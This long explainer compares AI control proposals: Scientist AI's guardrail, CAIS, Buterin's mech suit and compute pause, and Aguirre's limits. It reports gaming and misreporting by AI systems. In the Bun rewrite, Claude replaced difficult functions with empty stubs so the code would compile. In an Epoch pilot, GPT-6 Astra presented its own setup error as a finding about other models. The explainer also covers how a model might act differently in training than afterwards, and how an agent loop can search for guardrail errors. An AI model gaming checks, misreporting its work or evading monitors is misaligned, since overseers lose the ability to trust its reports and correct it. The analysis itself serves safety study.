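A network might develop an internal process that pursues a goal even if nobody rewards that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find it, or produce a coordinated pattern of wrong estimates. The wrong estimates would raise the loss, and according to the argument about R_shell, such patterns are rare.

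The penalty for a few wrong estimates could be very small. If questions about harm make up 1% of the training questions, and the Predictor gives false reassurance on one in 1,000 of those, only one training question in 100,000 is affected, which would barely change the average loss. The paper requires developers to give harm questions a substantial weight in training, which helps, but the reply still depends mostly on dangerous Predictors being rare.

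A related problem is that a network may contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps by putting its reasons into sentences, and Q uses the same language for hidden causes as for observed facts. But a network might detect a molecular property that nobody has a word for. Bengio and his co-authors admit that they have only partly solved this problem, but argue that any serious harm would still require a coordinated set of errors.

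The same problem affects even the simplest questions. The Predictor is supposed to learn that "X is true" is about the world, but it might learn that it means "well-informed people would say X". The two readings give different answers only when experts share a mistake, which is when a superhuman Predictor would be most useful. The paper argues that the Predictor will learn the first reading because facts help cause what people say, so one fact can explain many statements by different people in different languages. It treats this as an assumption for researchers to test, for example by asking the same question in several wordings and translations.

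Some outside doubts are more practical. *BGR's LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* objects that LawZero must also persuade AI companies to use its system. *AI Safety* describes the Predictor as an important component but calls for partly independent controls around it. These controls would help most against the shared faults that could defeat the safety bound, provided they didn't come from the same data and training as the Predictor.

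### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July announcement of the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim concerns only hidden goals, and the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. An accurate Predictor would be very useful to someone who wanted to make a toxin, and a thief who copied it could run it without the guardrail.

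It also does not cover honest errors. If a chemical causes cancer but no data yet suggest this, the posterior will underestimate the danger, and so will a perfect Predictor. The guardrail would then allow advice to use the chemical.

Designers also have to define which events count as harmful. The paper concedes that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. It argues that a rougher definition is enough here because training never optimises the Predictor against it. An agent that searched for actions the guardrail would accept might still find harmful ones that the definition misses.

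The rest of the design depends on contextualisation, but the paper only lists requirements for it, and nobody has supplied a finished algorithm. Software would have to classify billions of records, deciding, for example, whether a table of temperatures is a direct measurement or only a laboratory's claim to have made one. The paper treats doubtful cases as claims by default, which is cautious but leaves fewer plain facts from which the Predictor can learn what "true" means.

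The proof also concerns a single Predictor. It doesn't show that several would be safe together, or that an agent built on one would be safe. LawZero says its current research includes extending the design to agents.

### LawZero's progress by late 2026

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports that the money will help establish a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

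The July 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests of contextualisation and the Predictor's caution to future work. In late November, LawZero's research list included design papers and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Predictor. The list also omitted the July paper, so it was incomplete.

The safety argument assumes that developers train the Predictor from scratch. Adapting an existing language model would be quicker, and the authors think experiments with adapted models could show whether their methods improve honesty and reasoning. But a guardrail made this way, as in the first stage of the 2025 plan, would not have the protection the theorem describes.

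LawZero tested whether language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, can notice interference with their own internal workings. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers either blanked out some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing when they interfered. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

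Developers have used the blanking technique during training and sometimes add noise when a finished model is running. A model might therefore be able to tell from its internal signals whether it is in training. If a Predictor could do this, it might give accurate estimates of harm throughout training and false ones afterwards, and developers could not detect this from its training loss.

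## Who stays in charge

Even with a perfectly honest Predictor, somebody would still have to decide what to do with its estimates. Suppose a hospital network learns at ten in the evening that attackers can copy patient records through a flaw in 400 of its computers. The manufacturer has released a patch, but each computer must restart to install it, which takes ten minutes. The day staff arrive at six. Most of the computers are in offices, but 30 display the heartbeats of patients in intensive care.

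### One night's repair under four designs

If the hospital uses an ordinary agent, the head of IT gives it one instruction, to patch every machine by six, and an administrator's password. The agent lists the machines, chooses an order and begins. At two o'clock an intensive-care computer won't restart because a nurse is using it. The agent could wait, skip the machine or force it to restart, and the instruction doesn't specify which. The head of IT set the goal but never saw the plan. She can stop the work by cancelling the password if she is awake and the agent hasn't obtained another.

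With a mech suit, a night technician does the repair with an AI that sorts the machines by ward and suggests an order. She moves intensive care to four o'clock because she knows two patients are leaving the ward at three. The AI may patch the offices by itself, twenty machines at a time, but must ask her before restarting anything near a patient. If she had to confirm all 400 machines, she would have 72 seconds for each. When the nurse objects, the technician tells the AI to come back in half an hour, and it rearranges the rest of the schedule.

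Under CAIS, the hospital's duty manager commissions the repair from several services. One planning service offers a schedule that finishes by three but restarts whole wards at once. Another offers one that takes until half past five but keeps most of each ward's screens running throughout. A critic points out that the faster schedule would leave the intensive-care nurses without heartbeat displays for ten minutes, and the manager picks the slower one. A patching service then receives a password that works only on the 400 machines and expires at six. A monitoring service suspends the work if more than three machines fail to restart.

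Drexler distinguishes between participating in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. The technician in the mech suit participates all night. The duty manager guides the repair for a few minutes and can then leave most of the monitoring to software.

Scientist AI's Predictor can't patch anything. The staff could ask it how likely each restart is to interrupt a patient's care and then patch the machines themselves, but they would struggle to finish all 400 in a night. More realistically, an ordinary program or an agent would do the patching while the guardrail checked each step. Bengio and colleagues want any agency a job requires to come from code that people can audit, so a program that works through an approved list fits their design better than an agent that makes its own list.

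The duty manager still sets the goal, but the guardrail can block actions she wants, based on a list of harms that other people chose months ago. Suppose the list includes interrupting a patient's monitoring but not the theft of records. Restarting a machine adds a small risk of a listed harm and leaving it alone adds none, so the guardrail may block all thirty restarts in intensive care while the attackers go on copying records. If the list included theft, the guardrail might allow the restarts.

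| | Ordinary agent | Mech suit | CAIS | Scientist AI as a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Head of IT | Technician, on the hospital's behalf | Duty manager | Duty manager |
| Forms the plan | The agent | Technician and AI together | Competing planning services | Staff, or the agent under the guardrail |
| Approves the plan | Nobody, beyond the first instruction | Technician | Duty manager, after hearing the critics | Duty manager, subject to the guardrail |
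| Executes it | The agent | The AI, asking first near patients | Patching service with a limited password | A program or agent, never the Predictor |
| Can stop it | Head of IT, if she notices | Technician, at any time | Duty manager or monitoring service | Duty manager or guardrail |

The first column describes an agent with hardly any supervision. A careful hospital could give its agent a password with limited access and insist on seeing its plan, and would then have something close to the mech suit or CAIS. Both can work with existing models because they mostly change the arrangements around the model. Scientist AI, as Bengio now describes it, also needs a model that nobody has trained yet.

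### Individuals, institutions and rule-makers

The mech suit puts an individual operator in charge. The technician can apply her knowledge of the ward directly to the repair, and her mistakes affect only one hospital. It is also clear who is responsible if a heart monitor fails, because everyone knows who approved the restart.

CAIS gives authority to whoever commissions the work and chooses among the results, usually an organisation. Much then depends on which options the services offer. The duty manager chose between a fast schedule and a slow one. If the supplier stopped offering slow schedules, she would choose between two fast ones and might never know what was missing. Drexler relies on competition and on services that check one another, but these safeguards will help only if the competing services are independent.

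In Scientist AI, the people who ask the questions share authority with the people who write the harm list and set the threshold in advance. If a thousand hospitals use the same guardrail, one committee decides for all of them, even in situations its members didn't foresee. The threshold can't be derived mathematically, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as a number that comes from outside the system.

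A hospital could combine the three proposals. The technician might use a mech suit, order schedules from planning services and submit the restarts to a guardrail. The hospital would have to decide in advance whether the technician can override the guardrail when it blocks a restart.

### Concentrated power

Buterin prefers individual operators partly because he fears concentrated power. No single person can easily command a thousand technicians in a thousand hospitals. But if all their suits contain the same model, and it tends to leave intensive care until last, most technicians will accept its suggestion, and most of the hospitals will leave intensive care until last without anyone having told them to. In his March 2026 talk, Buterin warned that tendencies in a very small amount of AI code and data could pull the whole world in one direction. He wants better tools for retraining models,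 so that people can adapt them to their own purposes.

Secrecy also concentrates power. The hospital can't ask forty ward managers whether to begin the repair tonight, because one of them might reveal the flaw. Buterin suggests that each member of a group could have a "shadow", a language model that imitates her judgement. The shadow would examine the secret inside a sealed computation and output only a decision. The ward managers could then vote without learning about the flaw. But they couldn't inspect the reasoning afterwards without exposing the secret.

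All four designs weaken an old check on power, which is that leaders need other people to carry out their orders. A hospital director who wanted to destroy the records of a fatal mistake would once have needed a technician to do it, and the technician could have refused or called the police.

A director using an AI mech suit may not need anyone else's cooperation to delete the files, because she can approve the confirmation request herself. A second model might block the deletion, but she can remove that model if she runs the suit on her own computer. Buterin's safeguards protect an operator from a mistaken or hijacked AI, but they do much less to protect other people from the operator.

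Under CAIS, she would need several services to do the work, and their suppliers might have configured them to report anything suspicious. She could avoid detection by dividing the job into harmless-looking pieces. For example, one service could list the files that nobody has opened this year, and another could free up space by deleting everything on the list. Drexler includes empowering bad actors among the risks of his model.

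A guardrail that knew about both steps could in principle recognise their combined effect, because it estimates what will happen instead of just checking whether each step looks normal. It would stop the director if destroying evidence were on the harm list and she couldn't change the list. If she controlled the list, she could delete that entry. Bengio and colleagues leave this kind of misuse outside their safety argument. Of the three proposals, Scientist AI protects best against a user with bad aims, but it hardly protects against an owner with bad aims. The hospital would need an outside body to control the list, and that body would then have the power to decide which harms the guardrail blocks.

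### What happened to human-computer chess teams

People can be in charge of work without improving it. Chess players were among the first to find out how long a human partner remains useful. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The following year he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers. A month later they played a match in which both could consult a computer during the games, and they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

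In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players, but they were better at deciding which program to consult and which lines to examine further. For years afterwards, people cited such teams as evidence that humans and machines would always do better together.

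Chess programs kept improving, and a player who overrules a top program today usually chooses a worse move. Buterin thinks people stopped adding anything to the programs' play only in the ten years before 2024. If so, people remained useful for more than fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory. Chess may be a poor guide to how long they will stay useful in other fields, because its rules never change and every game has a clear result, which makes it unusually easy for a machine to practise.

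### Experiments on human-AI teams

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in other work. They searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people, an AI system and the two together performed. These papers described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 results to compare. The researchers registered their plan before the analysis, which makes it harder to choose a method because it gives the result they want.

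To compare experiments as different as diagnosing patients and classifying birds, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would beat about 74% of unaided people, but only about 41% of the scores from whichever was better alone.

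When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%, so the participants would have done better to copy the AI every time.

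If the person's and the AI's mistakes on the reviews were unrelated, they would both be wrong about the same 12% or so of reviews (0.45 × 0.27), so somebody who always knew which of them to trust could have reached 88% accuracy. The same calculation gives 95% for the birds, and the teams came fairly close to that. People could therefore have contributed on the reviews despite being less accurate than the AI, but they couldn't tell when to rely on their own judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine.

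The technician in the mech suit may have the same difficulty. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision, as she does in the suit. She improves the repair as long as she knows things about the wards that the AI doesn't. Once the AI knows more than she does, her corrections may start to do harm, and she may not notice.

The analysis also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for designs that rely on people reading reasons, such as plans with critics' comments or a Predictor's probability with supporting statements. The experiments used older systems, whose explanations may have been poor, but better explanations may not be enough if readers can't judge them.

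The division of work may matter more. When the task was to choose among fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better on average (g = 0.19), though there were only 34 such results and the gain could be chance. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI beforehand, which is roughly what Drexler recommends. Their average was also positive, but too uncertain to rely on.

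The results vary enormously around the averages, and chance accounts for only about 2% of that variation. The analysis also left out any task that a person or an AI couldn't do alone, which would exclude most of the work people want a mech suit for. All the experiments came out before the capable agents of 2026.

A later study found a clearer benefit in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were significantly more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes.

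Suppose three diagnosticians are each right 70% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, a majority vote is right 70% of the time too. If their mistakes are unrelated, it is right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of cases. A doctor can therefore improve the group without being its best member. And if a fixed rule combines the answers, nobody has to work out whom to trust. But the doctor in such a group has one vote among several and is no longer in charge. A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnoses may have to give up the doctor's final say, at least when the machines are good enough to outvote her.

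### One engineer and half a million lines

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains that Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. He supervised the work alone, and it took 11 days. The original program had about 535,000 lines, so the AI got through

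535,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 48,600 lines a day

To check all the code, someone reading for sixteen hours a day would have to get through about fifty lines a minute. At its fastest, the AI wrote 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing old and new versions side by side, but one person could not have checked all of it properly in that time.

He supervised the process instead. Before Claude wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with it how to translate common patterns. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, which he read. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

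When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions rather than the code. Two minutes into the first full run, some copies began using commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, meaning the computer would accept it as valid code, and Claude achieved this by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. It had also begun to write long comments justifying its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

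The human still contributed by noticing problems such as the empty functions, which satisfied his request as he had worded it but weren't what he wanted.

He merged the new version only after it had passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks, and after he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a safety check. Zig always ran the check, but Rust removed it from the finished program, along with the instruction. Such faults got past the tests, the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading.

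Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He isn't neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but anyone can run the result. Formally, he had the authority of an operator in a mech suit, because he set the goal, could stop the work at any time and gave the final approval. In practice, the work looked more like Drexler's open agency, with separate copies of Claude writing and criticising while a person adjusted the rules.

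This kind of supervision depends on good tests. Sumner had years of tests and an old program that defined the right behaviour. Similarly, the hospital can use a program to check whether an office computer has restarted with the patch installed. But the duty manager has no such test for deciding whether protecting patients' records is worth risking ten minutes without heart monitors.

### A proof that outran its guide

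Mathematics has an even stricter test. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In his account of the work, Alpöge wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

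Alpöge describes making a real contribution. He directed work on how to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simplified version of the problem, then guided it to the right setting for applying the same approach to the actual problem. After that, he wrote, Claude took dozens of steps that surprised him, and he began to feel in awe of it.

He chose the direction, and Claude did much of the work that followed. Licklider had expected people to supply the goals and hypotheses while machines did the routine work, but here Claude also took some of the most original steps. We can't tell from a single case whether Claude would have found the same direction without him. A mathematician who knew less about the field might not have known which direction to choose.

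People weren't the main judges of the result either. Alpöge released the proof in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains the language verified it. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. People still had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much less work than following the argument. If a hospital could specify a safe repair as exactly as mathematicians can specify a theorem, it could let a machine do nearly all the approving.

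In Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind the proof will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If he is right, people will remain useful longest on tasks for which nobody can write such a test.

### Work without a clear test

Epoch AI has tried to measure how well AI does work of that kind. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The three writers would have rejected or revised every output if a colleague had submitted it.

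The models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when it called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who read only the conclusion would have learned something false. To catch the error, someone had to check how Astra had set up the experiment, and that takes much of the knowledge needed to run it.

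Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a similar gap in AI research itself. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. In the article's subtitle, they warn that AI "will claim otherwise".

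In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave a newer model one paragraph of instructions and no feedback, and thought the resulting video was at the level of a human expert. He still found important areas where the model falls well behind people. But these gaps are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe and will probably be harder for a supervisor to find.

Epoch tested six models again in November, including newer versions of the leading two. Hong reports that even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index fell short of the standard for its staff. People therefore still add something to this work, though perhaps not for long. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over other tasks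 in the same way once AI reaches the standard for each.

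## What each proposal forbids

People who hand over one task after another to AI will eventually have an agent unless a rule stops them. A rule about training limits how developers may produce a model, for example by forbidding them to reward it for pleasing its users. A rule about products limits what they may build with the finished model, for example by requiring a banking assistant to ask before it moves money. A law binds everyone in a country, including people who disagree with it.

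Bengio, Drexler and Buterin have mostly written designs, which bind only those who choose to follow them. One company can follow Bengio's training rule while a competitor legally ignores it. Training rules are also hard for outsiders to check, because two models trained in different ways may give the same answers in every test. Rules about behavior are easier to check, since an inspector can at least see whether the banking assistant asks for approval.

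### One strict rule for the Predictor

Bengio's design has the strictest rule of the three, consequence-invariance, but it covers only training. The rule forbids developers from favouring a Predictor for the effects of its answers, even good effects such as preventing accidents. A Predictor trained that way would be learning to steer events, and it might exaggerate a risk to make people act.

The rest of the system may have as much agency as the job requires, as long as ordinary code supplies it. Suppose a laboratory wants to run chemical experiments overnight. The code could list possible experiments, use the Predictor to estimate what each would probably show, pick the most informative one and send instructions to a robot. Bengio and his co-authors require such code to choose by explicit criteria that people have audited, and they require a guardrail to check its choices before they take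 effect. The laboratory would still have an agent in the ordinary sense, but its goal would be written in code that an auditor can read.

This second requirement is a product rule and is much looser. It specifies where a goal has to be, but not which goals are acceptable.

### Aims and advice

Drexler's proposal forbids almost nothing. He argues that unified agents offer "no compelling value", because services can do whatever an agent could do for its owner, including coordinating other services. A company that believes this doesn't need to be stopped from building a unified agent, because it has no reason to build one.

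But Drexler expected somebody to build one anyway "unless actively prevented", and he didn't say who should prevent it. He came closest to a prohibition when he suggested safety guidelines under which developers would keep to the services model, which he thought would make AI safer without slowing its development. Such guidelines would have to define a service, and Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A translator that stops after each page is clearly a service, but a research assistant that plans its own week, requests its own computing time and reports on Friday could count as either.

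Buterin rejects self-replicating artificial life, which he calls AI done wrong. This is a judgement about what people should aim for, and he has not proposed a ban. In *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), he admits that his 2023 essay contained only "vague appeals" against building risky forms of superintelligence.

### Buterin's liability rules

Buterin wrote the 2025 essay partly to answer a criticism from AI safety researchers. They had told him that speeding up protective technology would be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He responded with two legal measures, and said he would support the stronger one only if he became convinced that the weaker one wasn't enough.

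Liability, the weaker measure, lets people sue for the damage an AI causes. Buterin would hold users mainly liable, since they decide what the AI does. He expects this to push people towards mech suits, because a suit that keeps responding to its user won't cause a catastrophe unless the user wants one.

Suppose an accountant could save $200 a month by letting her AI work without confirmations, but doing so would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of $500,000 of damage to somebody else. If she has to pay for the damage, her expected cost is $500 a month, so she keeps the confirmations. But if she owns only $20,000, she can't lose more than that, so her expected cost falls to $20 a month and she switches the confirmations off.

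Buterin thinks people can overstate this problem, because an AI company's average customer is rich enough to be worth suing, and the company will want its products to keep such customers out of court. He would still extend liability to developers and to companies that run models for others, so that somebody with money has a reason to be careful. He suggests a kind of tax on control, in which a company has greater legal obligations if it keeps control of its model than if it gives control away. A company that has published its model's weights can't refuse a user, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

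He also proposes making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over while doing something catastrophic. If the hospital left the flaw in its 400 computers and an AI used them in such an attack, the hospital would have to pay. That would strongly encourage hospitals to install patches, but it could also ruin a hospital that had taken reasonable care.

Buterin considers armies the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and lawsuits will not deter an army. He expects any safety law to exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. This is one reason his stronger measure relies on hardware.

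### The pause button

Buterin's stronger measure would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

One way to do it is to register AI hardware and verify where it is. Buterin also describes a more elaborate version, in which manufacturers put a trusted chip into every piece of industrial AI equipment. The equipment would stop unless the chip received digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies couldn't keep one data centre running without keeping them all running, and a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. Laptops and phones would have no such chip, and Buterin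 thinks the nuisance of connecting every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

Because all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could stop the world's AI data centres. That makes a pause easy to start, perhaps too easy. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a strike, say, or a diplomatic quarrel. Three bodies and 52 weeks make 156 signatures, and the chance of getting through a year without an unplanned shutdown is

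0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 21%

Each body would have to be about a hundred times more reliable to bring the risk of an unplanned shutdown below 2% a year.

How much time a pause gains depends on how fast computing power is growing. If the amount available for AI grew fourfold every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about 1.7 years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level 3.3 years earlier. Models that companies had already trained would still exist, and some could run on the remaining hardware. Buterin argues that a reduction of this size could still decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI. He calls both of his measures stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years before.

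A pause also applies equally to all AI, so it would stop a mech suit that relied on a remote server as well as an autonomous agent.

In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Asianet Newsable reports that Vitalik Buterin disagreed, and argued for building the ability to pause AI rather than slowing it down immediately. His view seems to have shifted since then. In November 2026 *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) described him as backing a slowdown in the data centre race. The following month EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* listed international oversight, cryptographic checks and open access to models among the safeguards he wants. These are meant to prevent concentrated control of advanced AI, and would apply to both agents and tools.

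### Bengio's calls for new laws

Bengio has called for government restrictions that go well beyond what his design requires of developers. In 2024, before the first Scientist AI paper, he wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* with Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper called on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI, limit its autonomy in important social roles and halt work on it if it showed worrying abilities. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, and would be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. In October 2025 Bengio also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

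A country could adopt these policies without anyone building a Scientist AI, but a design that comes with a safety argument becomes more valuable if the law requires developers to argue that their systems are safe. The 2025 statement might delay Bengio's own project, since it makes no exception for a superintelligence that only predicts.

### Aguirre's limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

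Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, has written the most detailed legal plan of this kind. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy but can only drive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert at one task and takes no actions. Aguirre calls such systems tool AI and thinks they can provide nearly everything people want from AGI.

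He sorts systems by how many of the three properties they have:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Sometimes a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
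| Above either computing limit | A ban, until countries agree to lift the limit | The same ban |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. The plan conditionally bans systems strong in all three properties. The *Keep The Future Human* website says they "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure", and nobody can currently offer such a guarantee. The plan unconditionally bans only systems above the computing limits.

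Aguirre would set those limits at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second when the system is running. An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. By his rough estimate of what one chip can do, the speed limit equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a cluster working that fast would reach the total in

10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

No developer had trained a system with that much computation when he wrote in March 2025. Developers would have to report any system above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

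Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this without watching everybody. Timing a chip's reply to a signed message could help show where it is. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip must be no more than 300 kilometres away. Chips could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission, much as in Buterin's scheme. The United States and China would have to agree to the limits, which a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise.

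Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, one that needed 10²⁷ operations would need only about 10²⁵ five years later. He would let the agency lower the limits to keep up. Buterin made a similar criticism of SB-1047, a proposed Californian law that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very strong model for about $6 million. Aguirre's second limit helps somewhat, because it also covers systems that take little computation to train but a great deal to run.

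Aguirre also wants liability, but for the people who create and operate the most dangerous systems. They would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken every precaution, and executives could face criminal charges for the worst failures. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was either weak, narrow or passive, or safe and controllable. He also thinks it would be wise to forbid self-replicating and evolving systems, which would outlaw the artificial life that Buterin rejects as an aim.

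The computing limits might also help Drexler's design, which Aguirre mentions as a way to combine simple components into a capable system that people can control. He accepts that this may take more engineering than training one huge network, but the extra work becomes worthwhile if the law forbids that network. However, the same limits could rule out a very large Predictor, even though it has no autonomy.

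### Six lines that make an agent

Each design permits something that a short program can turn into an agent. Let G be any goal:

```
repeat until G is true:
    situation = observe()
    options = propose_actions(situation, G)
    best = the option most likely to bring about G
    if approved(best):
        execute(best)
```

To build this from a Predictor, a programmer makes the fourth line query it for the probability of G if someone carried out each option. In the haulage firm example, engineers plan to switch off the delivery system at noon, and G is "every parcel arrives on time today". The Predictor estimates an 82% chance if the system loads the vans as planned, and 96% if it also sends the engineers to the wrong depot. The Predictor doesn't distort these estimates to favour an outcome, and it would give the same numbers to a manager who wanted to prevent the trick. The loop picks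 the second option because its probability is higher. The argument about instrumental goals therefore applies to the whole program, although the Predictor has no goals.

The loop doesn't break the training rule, because nobody has rewarded the Predictor for the parcels and its parameters never change. If "approved" stands for the guardrail and people have audited the goal, the loop also satisfies the rule about auditable code. Removing the guardrail breaks that rule, but nothing in the Predictor can detect the change or refuse to answer.

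The 2026 safety guarantee does not cover either version, since it concerns only misalignment arising inside the Predictor. There is a good reason for this gap. The proof relies on the idea that serious harm takes many mistakes that happen to fit together, but a loop that compares thousands of actions is effectively searching for mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. If the loop tries 10,000 harmful actions that would each help to achieve G, the chance that at least one gets through is

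1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In CAIS, a planning service can supply the options and choose among them, and other services can carry them out. Suppose the planning service may run for only an hour at a time. Before each hour ends, it writes a note about what remains to be done and orders another hour of planning. After a year, 8,760 planning sessions have pursued the same goal, but no service has broken Drexler's definition, because each session had a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into something that behaves like a unified agent. He describes most of the parts, including one model that predicts an action's results and another that predicts whether people will approve. In his example, they help to steer a car to a destination its passenger has chosen, and the task ends when the car arrives. The planning loop has no such end, and it leaves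 out the critics and the human choice that he recommends.

In the mech suit proposal, the operator approves the AI's actions by clicking. She can remove this approval step, or keep raising the amount the AI may spend without asking until it never has to ask. Both changes go against Buterin's advice, but no law forbids them. Under his liability rule, she would have to pay if the AI then harmed someone, provided that the victim could find her and she had the money.

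Aguirre's plan comes closest to forbidding the loop. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without supervision, and adding the six-line loop is easy. A Predictor with expert knowledge of many subjects would therefore be strong in all three properties even before anybody wrote the loop, and its developers would need permission to train it. The computing limits would restrict the loop less, because running it for a year at 10¹⁸ operations a second would use about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3% of the permitted total.

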